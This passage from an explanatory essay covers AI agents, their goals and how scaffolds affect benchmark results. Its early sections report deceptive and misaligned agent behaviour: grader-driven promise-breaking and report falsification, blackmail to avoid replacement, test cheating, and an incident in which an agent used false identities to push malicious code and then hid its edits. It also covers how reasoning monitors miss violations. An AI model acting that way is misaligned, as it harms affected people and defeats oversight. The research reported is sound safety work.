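A model can also act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down, so the researchers changed those beliefs and measured the effect. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at any cost. The first copy should be more honest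 if the model follows its developer, and the second if it follows the grader.

In the main honesty test, the agent has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needs for the task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3 from a single training run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
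|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promise far more often than the early version when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Its behaviour had therefore become much more dependent on the grader, not simply less honest. A second test, in which the agent could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

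Højmark and colleagues also tested the model on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model's average preference for the grader over other parties grew during training. Its preference between two other parties who disagreed changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions just absorbed the documents better. The trend was weaker on some tests, though, and the researchers don't know why.

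To check the method, the researchers trained three other models, each to please one known party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party. It was less reliable for the user-pleasing model, which appeared to side slightly with the grader on three of four tests. The researchers think this model learned its preference poorly.

The results apply to intermediate versions of o3, not to the model OpenAI released, and mainly to coding. They also do not show whether the model pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. But they are strong evidence that part of an agent's goal can be in the weights, because the promise test's instructions did not include pleasing a grader and both copies received the same written task.

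A defender of the role-playing view could say that o3 had learned to play a character who seeks reward. If o3 plays that character whenever it works as a coding agent, it makes little practical difference whether the model itself seeks reward.

None of the four views explains all of this evidence. The prompt usually determines the task, and the scaffold keeps the agent working on it. But training influences how the model interprets the task and which instructions it is reluctant to follow, and the agent's goal can change over a long trajectory. It seems best to treat the goal as a property of the whole system, and to retest a model when it moves to a new scaffold.

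### Harmful steps towards ordinary goals

An agent chooses most of its own sub-goals, and some are useful for almost any task. If the agent working on the shop's website needs a password to edit the photos, getting the password becomes the next step. Access, money, computing power and continuing to run are all useful in this way. Goals like these are often called instrumental because they are means to another goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue these instrumental goals even if their final goals were very different.

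An agent may try to prevent its own shutdown even if it has no survival instinct. Suppose its task is due tomorrow, and an email in its context says that the company will shut the agent down tonight. The shutdown is an obstacle to the task like any other, so the model may output a step to prevent it.

Anthropic tested a similar situation in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). A model managed email at a fictional company, with the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, although nobody had told it to protect itself or threaten anyone.

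Critics object that the researchers practically wrote the blackmail into the scenario. The affair served no other purpose, and the set-up closed off most of the harmless options. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might just be continuing the story. Anthropic itself describes such tests as simulations of difficult situations, not ordinary use, and says that designing them involves an enormous number of choices. The rates therefore don't measure how often agents blackmail people in real offices.

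Models may also notice that a situation is a test. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports on an OpenAI study of six models. In one test, depending on the model, 57% to 83.7% of attempts included a statement that the model might be in an evaluation. In real use of the coding agent Codex, the figure was 4.6% to 23.5%. But this doesn't necessarily mean that tests overstate how often models misbehave. In a variant of Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was a test.

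In July 2026, agents took harmful steps against real people while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of several models, which it had deliberately given internet access. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, an agent running on Claude Mythos mistakenly concluded that a public software project was part of the test. It tried to add malicious code to the project, which required approval from a volunteer maintainer. The agent researched the volunteer, created several accounts under false identities and used them to press for approval. It had earlier ruled out a method of attack that would cause real-world harm, but it continued even after concluding that the consequences were real.

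Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that when someone pointed out the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Each step follows from the one before, much as in the website example. Adding the code required approval, and approval required other people's support. An ordinary assignment is enough to explain this behavior without a hidden aim, which makes the incident more worrying in one respect.

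The incident partly answers the objection about artificial scenarios, since nobody scripted the volunteer or the false identities. But it was still a hacking test. The agents had instructions to attack something, and they lacked some of the safeguards in the public versions of their models. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that their sustained action against real people went beyond the task.

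Cheating is a milder and much more common example. In an AISI study, five leading models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs without being prompted to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not clearly cheat more often, and AISI attributes much of the variation to differences in training. ChaosGPT's user had to write destructive goals into the prompt, but here the user's goal was legitimate and the problem was how the models pursued it.

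### Are readable plans safer?

Herd (2023) and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) argued that scaffolded agents could be safer than other kinds of advanced AI because they plan in plain language. A developer can state the goal in words instead of hoping that training produces it. A person or a second model can read the plan and correct it before the agent acts.

The argument is strongest for text that later calls depend on. If an agent's notes list compressing the photos as the next job, later calls will probably do that, and editing the note will change what they do. In the original ReAct experiments, a person rescued a failing run by editing two of the agent's thoughts.

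A model's written reasoning is less reliable when it explains a choice, because the explanation can leave out what actually influenced the model. In early experiments that Mehta summarizes, researchers added misleading cues to a prompt, such as a suggested wrong answer. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. Exame describes a 2025 study in which Anthropic gave models hints about test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

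An explanation that leaves out a hint is not necessarily false, however. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures.

Another approach compares the written reasoning with what happens inside the model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, did this for nine open models. After each written step, they estimated from the network's internal values whether it had already settled on the correct answer, and checked whether the text had reached that answer. The internal estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. In the most common kind of mismatch, the model kept writing what looked like deliberation after its internal answer had stopped changing. Replacing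 this text with unrelated text made almost no difference to accuracy.

So a passage can look like careful thought and have no effect on the result. But the study used mostly short exam questions, and the agreement varied greatly between tests. A model that settles on an answer early may still describe it accurately. The results are weaker evidence about a plan for 50 tool calls, where most of the observations aren't available when the model writes the plan.

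A more basic reason to expect some plans to remain visible is that a transformer can't solve some problems without writing down intermediate steps. Developers can rely on this limit even if a model tends to conceal its plans, but it protects them less as models learn to do more without writing.

AISI reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Recent models can solve harder problems without written steps, and they are better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to. As recently as March, an OpenAI-led study of 13 models had found very little of this second ability, with success rates between 0.1% and 15.4%, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. AISI tested only what models can do when instructed. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*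 (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, adds that the models still struggle to keep up such omissions over very long reasoning, and that AISI gives no figures for how often they occur in ordinary use.

Even complete and honest-looking reasoning can mislead a monitor. In another AISI test, which Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a simulated security task in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. The reviewing model missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Nobody has explained the difference, and in other experiments reading the reasoning helped. A plausible justification may have made the violations look acceptable. A scaffold could guard against this by having one monitor judge the actions alone and another read the reasoning, and stopping the agent if either finds a problem.

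## How much the scaffold changes results

Changing the scaffold can double a model's score on one benchmark and barely affect it on another. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the gap between the best and worst scaffold for the same model ranges from less than one percentage point to more than 50. Some of this variation reflects real differences in the scaffold's effect, and some comes from experiments that changed several things at once.

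### A clean experiment and what spoils it

To isolate the scaffold's effect, researchers change only the scaffold and keep the model, tasks, budget and number of attempts the same. To compare models, they keep the scaffold fixed, but even that used to be rare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that researchers had run only two of its benchmarks with the same scaffold for four or more of the models it tested.

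Extra attempts can easily make a comparison misleading. If a model solves each task half the time, a team that counts the best of three attempts will report a success rate of 87.5%.

A team can also tune its scaffold to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 with a handmade scaffold scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

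The budget is harder to hold fixed, because the scaffold affects how many tokens a run uses. With the same limit on steps, one scaffold can cost several times as much to run as another. Researchers have to decide whether to fix steps, tokens, time or money, and each choice favours different scaffolds.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, came fairly close to a clean experiment and published the plan in advance. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a version in which the model writes a full plan before acting, and one in which it plays three roles (planner, actor and rater). The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points:

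| Model | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

Stronger Claude models depended less on the scaffold, as Starace had predicted, but only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the three roles.

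Two problems weaken the evidence for the 28-point gap. A software fault caused some Claude runs to fail, mostly in the two scaffolds with planning. The table leaves those runs out, and counting them as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools. The ReAct loop had a web browser instead of the search tool the others used, and it had no text editor.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of how a scaffold arranges its model calls. On the harder questions, Gemini scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the three roles. The arrangement can therefore affect results, though by less than the headline figure.

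### Large differences

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, hosted at Princeton University, lists results for the same model in different scaffolds. Its page *Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025)* includes these:

| Benchmark | Scaffold | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software) | SWE-Agent | 68.0% | $506 |
| | General scaffold | 34.0% | $128 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (scientific programming) | Claude Code | 62.2% | $68 |
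| | CORE-Agent | 37.8% | $97 |
| | General scaffold | 33.3% | $85 |
| GAIA | General scaffold | 74.5% | $178 |
| | Open Deep Research | 30.9% | $452 |

On the software tasks, SWE-Agent doubled the score but cost four times as much, so the budget wasn't fixed. The test, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, also has only 50 tasks, and the leaderboard shows one run for most combinations. Two runs of Claude Opus 4.1 with the same scaffold scored 54% and 68%. If we treat the 50 tasks as a random sample, a 95% interval for Sonnet's 34-point gap runs from about 16 to 52 points, so the gap is almost certainly real but its size is uncertain.

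Other models did even worse in the general scaffold. OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 50% to 2%, probably because its output didn't suit the scaffold rather than because it couldn't do the programming. Similarly, GPT-4o once scored zero on ALFWorld because the game couldn't interpret its replies.

The ARC-AGI-3 results depend on what the scaffold keeps between model calls. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, uses two set-ups. In the standard one, the model writes notes to carry forward. The adapted one also preserves the model's reasoning from earlier calls and compacts long histories, so a model that has worked out a game's rules doesn't have to rely on its notes to remember them.

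| Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI produced the higher one with its own set-up. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for GPT-6 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's run cost $19,000 with the adapted set-up and $26,000 with the standard one, so a larger budget doesn't explain the gap in scores.

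These scores depend on how many actions an agent takes, so they are not the share of games it solved. The score for each level is the number of actions a skilled human needed divided by the number the agent needed, squared, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that completed every level with 20% more actions than the human would score 69%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, but it could have completed far more than 70.3% of the levels.

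ARC Prize argues that a standard set-up makes the comparison between models fair. OpenAI replies that every benchmark measures a model together with the technology around it. Both are right. The standard score shows how models compare under the same conditions, while the adapted score is closer to what a developer can get from OpenAI's model, so readers need to know which one they are looking at. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement gives 99.9% as Astra's score without mentioning the set-up, although ARC Prize published both scores that day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

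### Similar scores at very different costs

Comparisons of popular coding scaffolds often find much smaller differences in accuracy. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

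Only the largest difference in accuracy was statistically significant. But with 50 tasks, a difference of 8 percentage points is only four tasks, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each scaffold also had its own ways of failing, which were the same with both models. OpenCode, for example, tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test, using 642 software tasks and three open-weight models in three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell, and Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading and editing files.

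| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

Token use again varied more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold, so a scaffold that reduces token use with one model may not do so with another.

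### The best scaffold depends on the model

In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li and colleagues ran five models in four scaffolds on 63 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. Two of the models swapped places depending on the scaffold:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | 7.9 points |
| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | -12.7 points |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | -17.5 points |
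| Pi | 30.2% | 60.3% | -30.2 points |

Each combination ran once, so Claude's lead of only five tasks in OpenHands could be chance. The gap between the two models changes by 38 points between OpenHands and Pi, which is much stronger evidence that scaffolds affect them differently.

The trajectories suggest some reasons. In one task from another benchmark, Kimi K3 had to move a text box in an image. It ran a script in the image editor GIMP but left out the command that closes the program, so GIMP hung. Pi's shell has no default time limit, so the run sat idle until its 40-minute deadline. GIMP also hung in openJiuwen, but the shell there stopped the command after 300 seconds and returned a timeout message. The model then worked out what was wrong, found that GIMP had already saved the image, checked it and finished in 11 minutes.

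GPT-6 Astra was less vulnerable to this problem because it set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in Pi. Kimi had a different problem in OpenHands, which ends a run after repeated identical errors. OpenHands stopped 48 of Kimi's runs because the model kept leaving out a required part of an edit command, and nearly all of those runs scored zero. Kimi did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing.

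Small differences in how a scaffold handles errors can therefore favour one model over another. But some failures had little to do with scaffold design. In Pi, 25 of Kimi's 62 runs on Terminal-Bench 4 ended when the connection to the model's provider broke. Li and colleagues counted these runs as failures because a more resilient scaffold might have recovered.

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 office and software tasks. No scaffold was best for every model. For nine of the models, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 5.0 to 9.5 points. For the small model Qwen3.8-27B, it was 39.2 points, from 25.9 in Goose to 65.1 in OpenCode.

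The researchers also tested how much it helps to match scaffolds to models. They used some of the tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then measured performance on the remaining tasks. Compared with using one good scaffold for every model, this changed the average score by at most 0.14 points but raised the share of tasks completed perfectly by about 2.6 points. Avoiding a bad match seems to matter more than finding the ideal one, at least on these tasks.

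*PolyWorkBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the scaffold had a large effect on one model and almost none on another across 67 multilingual office tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.923 in Claude Code and 0.698 in Codex, while GLM-5.1's four scores were within 0.009 of each other. These scores are from the best of three complete runs, although the table labels them "Pass@1", which normally means a single attempt. Taking the best attempt at each task instead shrinks the gap for Opus from 0.225 to 0.141, so Opus could evidently do some tasks in Codex that it failed in its best run there.

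### Why the results disagree

Specialised scaffolds do not always beat general ones. How well the model can use the tools is a better guide to results than whether the scaffold is specialised. SWE-Agent, a specialised scaffold, led on software tasks. But on GAIA, the general scaffold scored more than twice as high as Open Deep Research, which was built for web research, and on CORE-Bench, Claude Code beat a scaffold made for that benchmark.

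Mature coding scaffolds may give similar results because most offer a shell and some way to read and edit files. Current models can do a great deal with a shell alone. By September 2026, three models from different companies had scored between 96% and 97% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent. But Claude's scores on Terminal-Bench 4 differed by 27 points between OpenHands and Pi, even though those scaffolds also have similar tools. Terminal-Bench 4 tasks allow up to eight hours, so differences in time limits and error handling can matter more.

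High scores also hide differences between scaffolds, because a model that solves 97% of tasks can gain at most 3 points from a better scaffold. On 51 harder tasks that Dan and colleagues reported separately, Inkling's gap between scaffolds grew from 7.5 to 22 points and Kimi's from 1.7 to 8. GLM-5.3's gap was still only 2 points, so a lack of room for improvement doesn't fully explain the small gaps.

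Training could also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Li and colleagues cite an experiment called Polar, which trained one model separately in several scaffolds. Training added 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the scaffold made by the model's developer, but 22.6 points in Codex. One interpretation is that the model could already use Qwen Code and had to learn to use Codex.

Models probably benefit from familiarity with their own company's scaffold, but not enough to outweigh everything else. Claude Code was the best scaffold for Claude on two of Li and colleagues' three benchmarks and for Opus 4.8 on PolyWorkBench. But Codex was never the best scaffold for GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.5 did better in a third-party scaffold on PolyWorkBench.

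Very small models can depend heavily on the scaffold because they manage their own work poorly. In *Mingbird*, Wang and Huang (2026) built a scaffold that checks whether the required files exist before it accepts that a task is finished. A model with about two billion parameters scored 0.821 with this scaffold and 0.271 with the best of three others. Wang and Huang designed both the scaffold and the tasks, so the size of the gap needs independent confirmation. Yao and colleagues likewise found that weaker models varied more across scaffolds, but Starace's results for Opus show that strong models aren't always less sensitive.

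### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang et al.) argues that the scaffold often changes results when tasks are long and the models are about equally capable. The paper calls this the Binding Constraint Thesis. Its theoretical argument is that a model sees only what the scaffold puts in its context, so even a very capable model can't react to an error that the scaffold never returns.

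The study tested the thesis with three models and three scaffolds on 100 software tasks, running each combination twice. The minimal scaffold had no retries or context compression. The improved one added both, and the full one also had self-checks, loop detection and the ability to return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
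| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Zhang and colleagues averaged the variance within each row, which shows how much a model's score depends on the scaffold, and did the same for the columns to measure the effect of the model. The averages were 18.48 and 2.37, so the variance due to the scaffold was 7.8 times the variance due to the model.

Zhang and colleagues chose these models because they had nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard, and they designed the scaffolds to differ. Both choices push the ratio up. The same formula gives very different results for other experiments:

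| Experiment | Scaffold variance divided by model variance |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 7.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, all three models | 0.22 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2, without Inkling | 0.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4, five models and four scaffolds | 0.12 |

Leaving out one weak model nearly quadruples the ratio for SWE-Bench Pro V2. The ratio therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are included, and isn't a general measure of whether the model or the scaffold matters more.

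The changes in ranking are also weaker evidence than they appear. Zhang and colleagues count six reversals among nine comparisons, but three of them depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt out of 200.

Dan and colleagues' figures seem to point the other way. They calculated how much of the variance in whether an attempt succeeds comes from each source:

| Source | Share of variance |
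|---|---|
| Task | 31.7% |
| Model | 2.65% |
| Scaffold | 0.29% |
| Particular pairings of model and scaffold | 0.36% |
| Everything else, including chance | 65.0% |

The 0.3% figure is the scaffold's share of the variance in single-attempt outcomes, not its share of performance. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so even large differences in success rates explain little of that variance. If a model succeeds 40% of the time in one scaffold and 60% in another, with equal numbers of attempts, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each success rate is 0.1 away from the average, so the scaffold contributes 0.1² = 0.01, or 4% of the total. By this measure, the gap between 68% and 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would come to only about 12%.

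The model's share is also small, although Inkling averaged about 8 points less than the other two models. In this experiment, the choice among three models mattered more than the choice among three scaffolds. The figures don't show what would happen with a poor scaffold or with tasks that left more room for improvement.

The strong claim that the scaffold usually matters more than the model doesn't fit the evidence. Most of the gaps in *Harness-Bench* were below 10 points, while replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in an AutoGPT-style agent raised its success rate on household tasks more than sixfold. Better models can also do some of what the scaffold would otherwise do, as GPT-6 Astra did by setting its own time limits. Zhang and colleagues limit their claim to models of similar ability, which makes it more plausible but also closer to true by definition. If researchers choose models with nearly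 equal scores, almost anything else they vary will matter more than the choice of model.

Benchmark scores are hard to compare unless the scaffold is disclosed. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest of those scores, and it reached 55.4% in Claude Code. Comparing that 55.4% with a rival's score from the shared scaffold would overstate the model's advantage, because part of the gap comes from the software around it.

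Zhang and colleagues propose publishing every score with a "harness card" that lists the tools, the step and token limits, how the scaffold manages context, when it retries or stops, how it checks results, and what it permits the agent to do. They also suggest testing at least two models in at least two scaffolds. This could show whether a ranking depends on the scaffold, though it wouldn't settle which scaffold is best. Given the cost differences that Vats and Golev found, the card should also include token use.

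### When a weak scaffold hides an ability

For safety evaluations, the main danger is underestimating what a model can do. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can complete half of a set of hacking tasks. If the model completes 34% in the developer's scaffold but could complete 68% in another, it passes the test even though it needs stronger safeguards by the developer's own standard. After release, users can run the model in the better scaffold or build one themselves.

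This problem is called under-elicitation, because the test fails to bring out abilities the model already has. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. For this reason, METR treats its time horizons as reasonable lower bounds. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the rest. Such uneven effort can also distort comparisons between models.

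Evaluators can reduce the risk by trying several scaffolds and reading the trajectories of failed runs. In Wang and Huang's experiment, the smallest model made 54 runs in the three rival scaffolds, and 53 of them stopped within two minutes, although the limit was at least 90 minutes. Most of these runs stopped before the model had made a serious attempt, but an evaluator who saw only the scores might conclude that the tasks were too hard.

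Reporting the highest score from many scaffolds can overstate a model's ability, because the top scaffold may have scored well by chance or been tuned to the test. It is better to choose the scaffold on one set of tasks and measure the model on another, as Yao and colleagues did. An evaluator who is unsure whether a model has a dangerous ability may still prefer an estimate that is somewhat too high.

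Scaffolds may not affect every safety measurement this much. Starace describes a 2026 study by Gringras, with 62,808 observations of six models, which found that scaffolds had only small effects on safety benchmarks when the question format was the same. Those benchmarks measure how safely models behave, so the result offers little reassurance about hidden abilities.

Evaluators can't test scaffolds that don't exist yet, so a developer can leave a safety margin by requiring safeguards at a score below the level it considers dangerous. The 29-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives a rough idea of how large that margin might need to be, though it comes from one model on one coding benchmark.

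## Automatic scaffold design and training models to act

Engineers usually write scaffolds by hand and adjust them as they find faults. A program can automate some of this work by searching for a better scaffold without changing the model, or developers can train the model to need less help from the scaffold. Search has produced large gains from weak starting points, but it often does no better than making several attempts at each task. Training has replaced more of what scaffolds originally did, although software outside the model still has to carry out the model's actions.

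### Searching for a better scaffold

A scaffold is code, so a coding agent can rewrite it. Most search methods use some version of this loop:

```
archive = starting scaffolds and their scores
repeat:
    candidate = agent(archive)           # propose a change
    score = run(candidate, tasks)        # run the tasks
    archive = archive + (candidate, score)
return the scaffold with the best score
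```

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS; Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) used GPT-4 to write scaffolds for GPT-3.5, a cheaper model. It kept an archive of designs, starting with known methods such as self-consistency. In each of 30 rounds, GPT-4 read the archive, wrote a new design and reviewed it twice for novelty. If the code failed, GPT-4 had up to five attempts to fix it. The search helped a lot with mathematics and reading comprehension. On graduate-level science questions, it beat the best hand-made design by only 3 points, which could be chance.

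*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own scaffold. It is named after a theoretical machine that changes its code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, but it uses a test instead of a proof. In each of 80 rounds, a program picks a version of the agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That version reads the logs of its own runs, proposes one new feature and adds it. The new version stays in the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scores worse. Twice in the main experiment, a version that scored below its parent led to one that beat all its predecessors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a follow-up, found that an agent's own score is a poor guide to how much further it can improve, and uses its descendants' scores instead.

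Some of the techniques the search found were already known. The first version's editor could only show or replace whole files, and the search added the ability to view files by line and replace short passages. SWE-agent's developers had already found in 2024 that showing whole files hurt performance, so part of the gain came from fixing a weak starting point. The search also found best-of-n selection, in which the agent makes several attempts and a model picks the best.

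In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the source code, scores and trajectories of every earlier candidate scaffold. A typical run tested about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. The trajectories mattered most. On text classification, the best candidate reached 56.7% during the search when Claude Code could read the trajectories, and 41.3% when it had only code and scores.

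These are the main results of the three methods:

| Method | Test | Before or best hand-made | After search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | Mathematics | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot (several programming languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Meta-Harness | Text classification | 40.9% | 48.6% |
| Meta-Harness | TerminalBench-2 | 74.7% | 76.4% |

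### Overfitting and repeated attempts

The result in the last row comes from the same 89 tasks that Meta-Harness used for its search. *Learning from Research* (2026) points out that the main experiment of a similar method, Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE), also used the same tasks for search and evaluation. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small to split, and they checked the scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks.

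That check doesn't rule out luck. Suppose 60 scaffolds would each solve half of all tasks in the long run. If each attempts 30 tasks, the best score will average about 71%, but the winner will fall back to 50% on new tasks. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found this pattern in competition mathematics, where scaffolds chosen by search lost much of their accuracy on another year's problems and did worse than a plain majority vote.

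Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, a study led by the Allen Institute for AI, compared AHE with simpler uses of the same budget. Each method got five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1. In one condition the agents could use each task's tests, and in the other they had to judge their own work. These are averages over three models:

| Method | No tests: final answer correct | With tests: solved at least once |
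|---|---|---|
| One attempt, starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five successive revisions | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| Evolving one scaffold for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Adapting the scaffold to each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

The study also compares 82.0% for separate attempts with 69.7% for the evolved scaffold, but this exaggerates the gap because only the first figure counts the best of five attempts. The evolved scaffold scored only 2.1 points higher than the starting scaffold, so most of the apparent gain from evolution came from trying five times.

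A reusable scaffold could still be useful if it helped on new tasks, where a user may have no tests. Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best one and tested it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after evolution. The experiment could have missed a moderate gain because it had so few test tasks, and its search was short, at five rounds.

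Other studies found gains on new tasks. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, close to the 30.7% scored by the one evolved on Polyglot itself. Meta-Harness's text classifier averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, compared with 70.2% for the best hand-made scaffold. *HarnessBank* (2026) puts candidate scaffolds through a series of checks before accepting them. *Raven* (2026) reports that its scaffolds improved a 27-billion-parameter model's scores on unseen tasks from all seven benchmarks tested, but they were specific to the model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a scaffold evolved on three tasks helped with similar tasks and with another model, but did not clearly help with unrelated kinds of task.

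The starting point may explain much of the disagreement. The Darwin Gödel Machine began with a clumsy editing tool, while Wang and colleagues began with a plain shell, which strong models already use well. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) found that search could repay its cost on only two of the datasets tested. On the others, it would not do so however often people used the resulting agent.

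Adapting a scaffold during a task looks more promising when the task is unfamiliar and gives steady feedback. Wang and colleagues let agents write their own notes, tools and instructions while playing ARC-AGI-3 games. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 43.3 to 77.5 with the same limit of 2,000 actions. With notes alone, it reached 59.3. One tool the agents wrote compared successive frames of a game to find what had changed.

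### Training on successful runs

ReAct's experiments included an early example of training a model to act. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the right answer, then trained smaller versions of PaLM to reproduce them. On HotpotQA, the trained 8B model beat every prompting method on the 62B model, and the trained 62B model beat every prompting method on the 540B model.

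This kind of training, called fine-tuning, needs no handwritten trajectories beyond those in the original prompt. But the model learns only from approaches that already worked at least once, and a correct result doesn't guarantee a good example. Li and colleagues describe a task in which GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In three scaffolds, the model stopped and asked the user to complete it. Two of these scaffolds ended the run there, and those runs scored zero. The third automatically prompted the model to continue, and the model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the CAPTCHA's audio version and finished the task. Selecting examples by score would keep this run and discard the other two, which a developer might prefer.

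### Reinforcement learning on whole trajectories

Reinforcement learning lets a model learn from its own attempts, including failed ones. The aim is to find the weights θ that give the highest average reward:

**J(θ) = E[R(τ)]**

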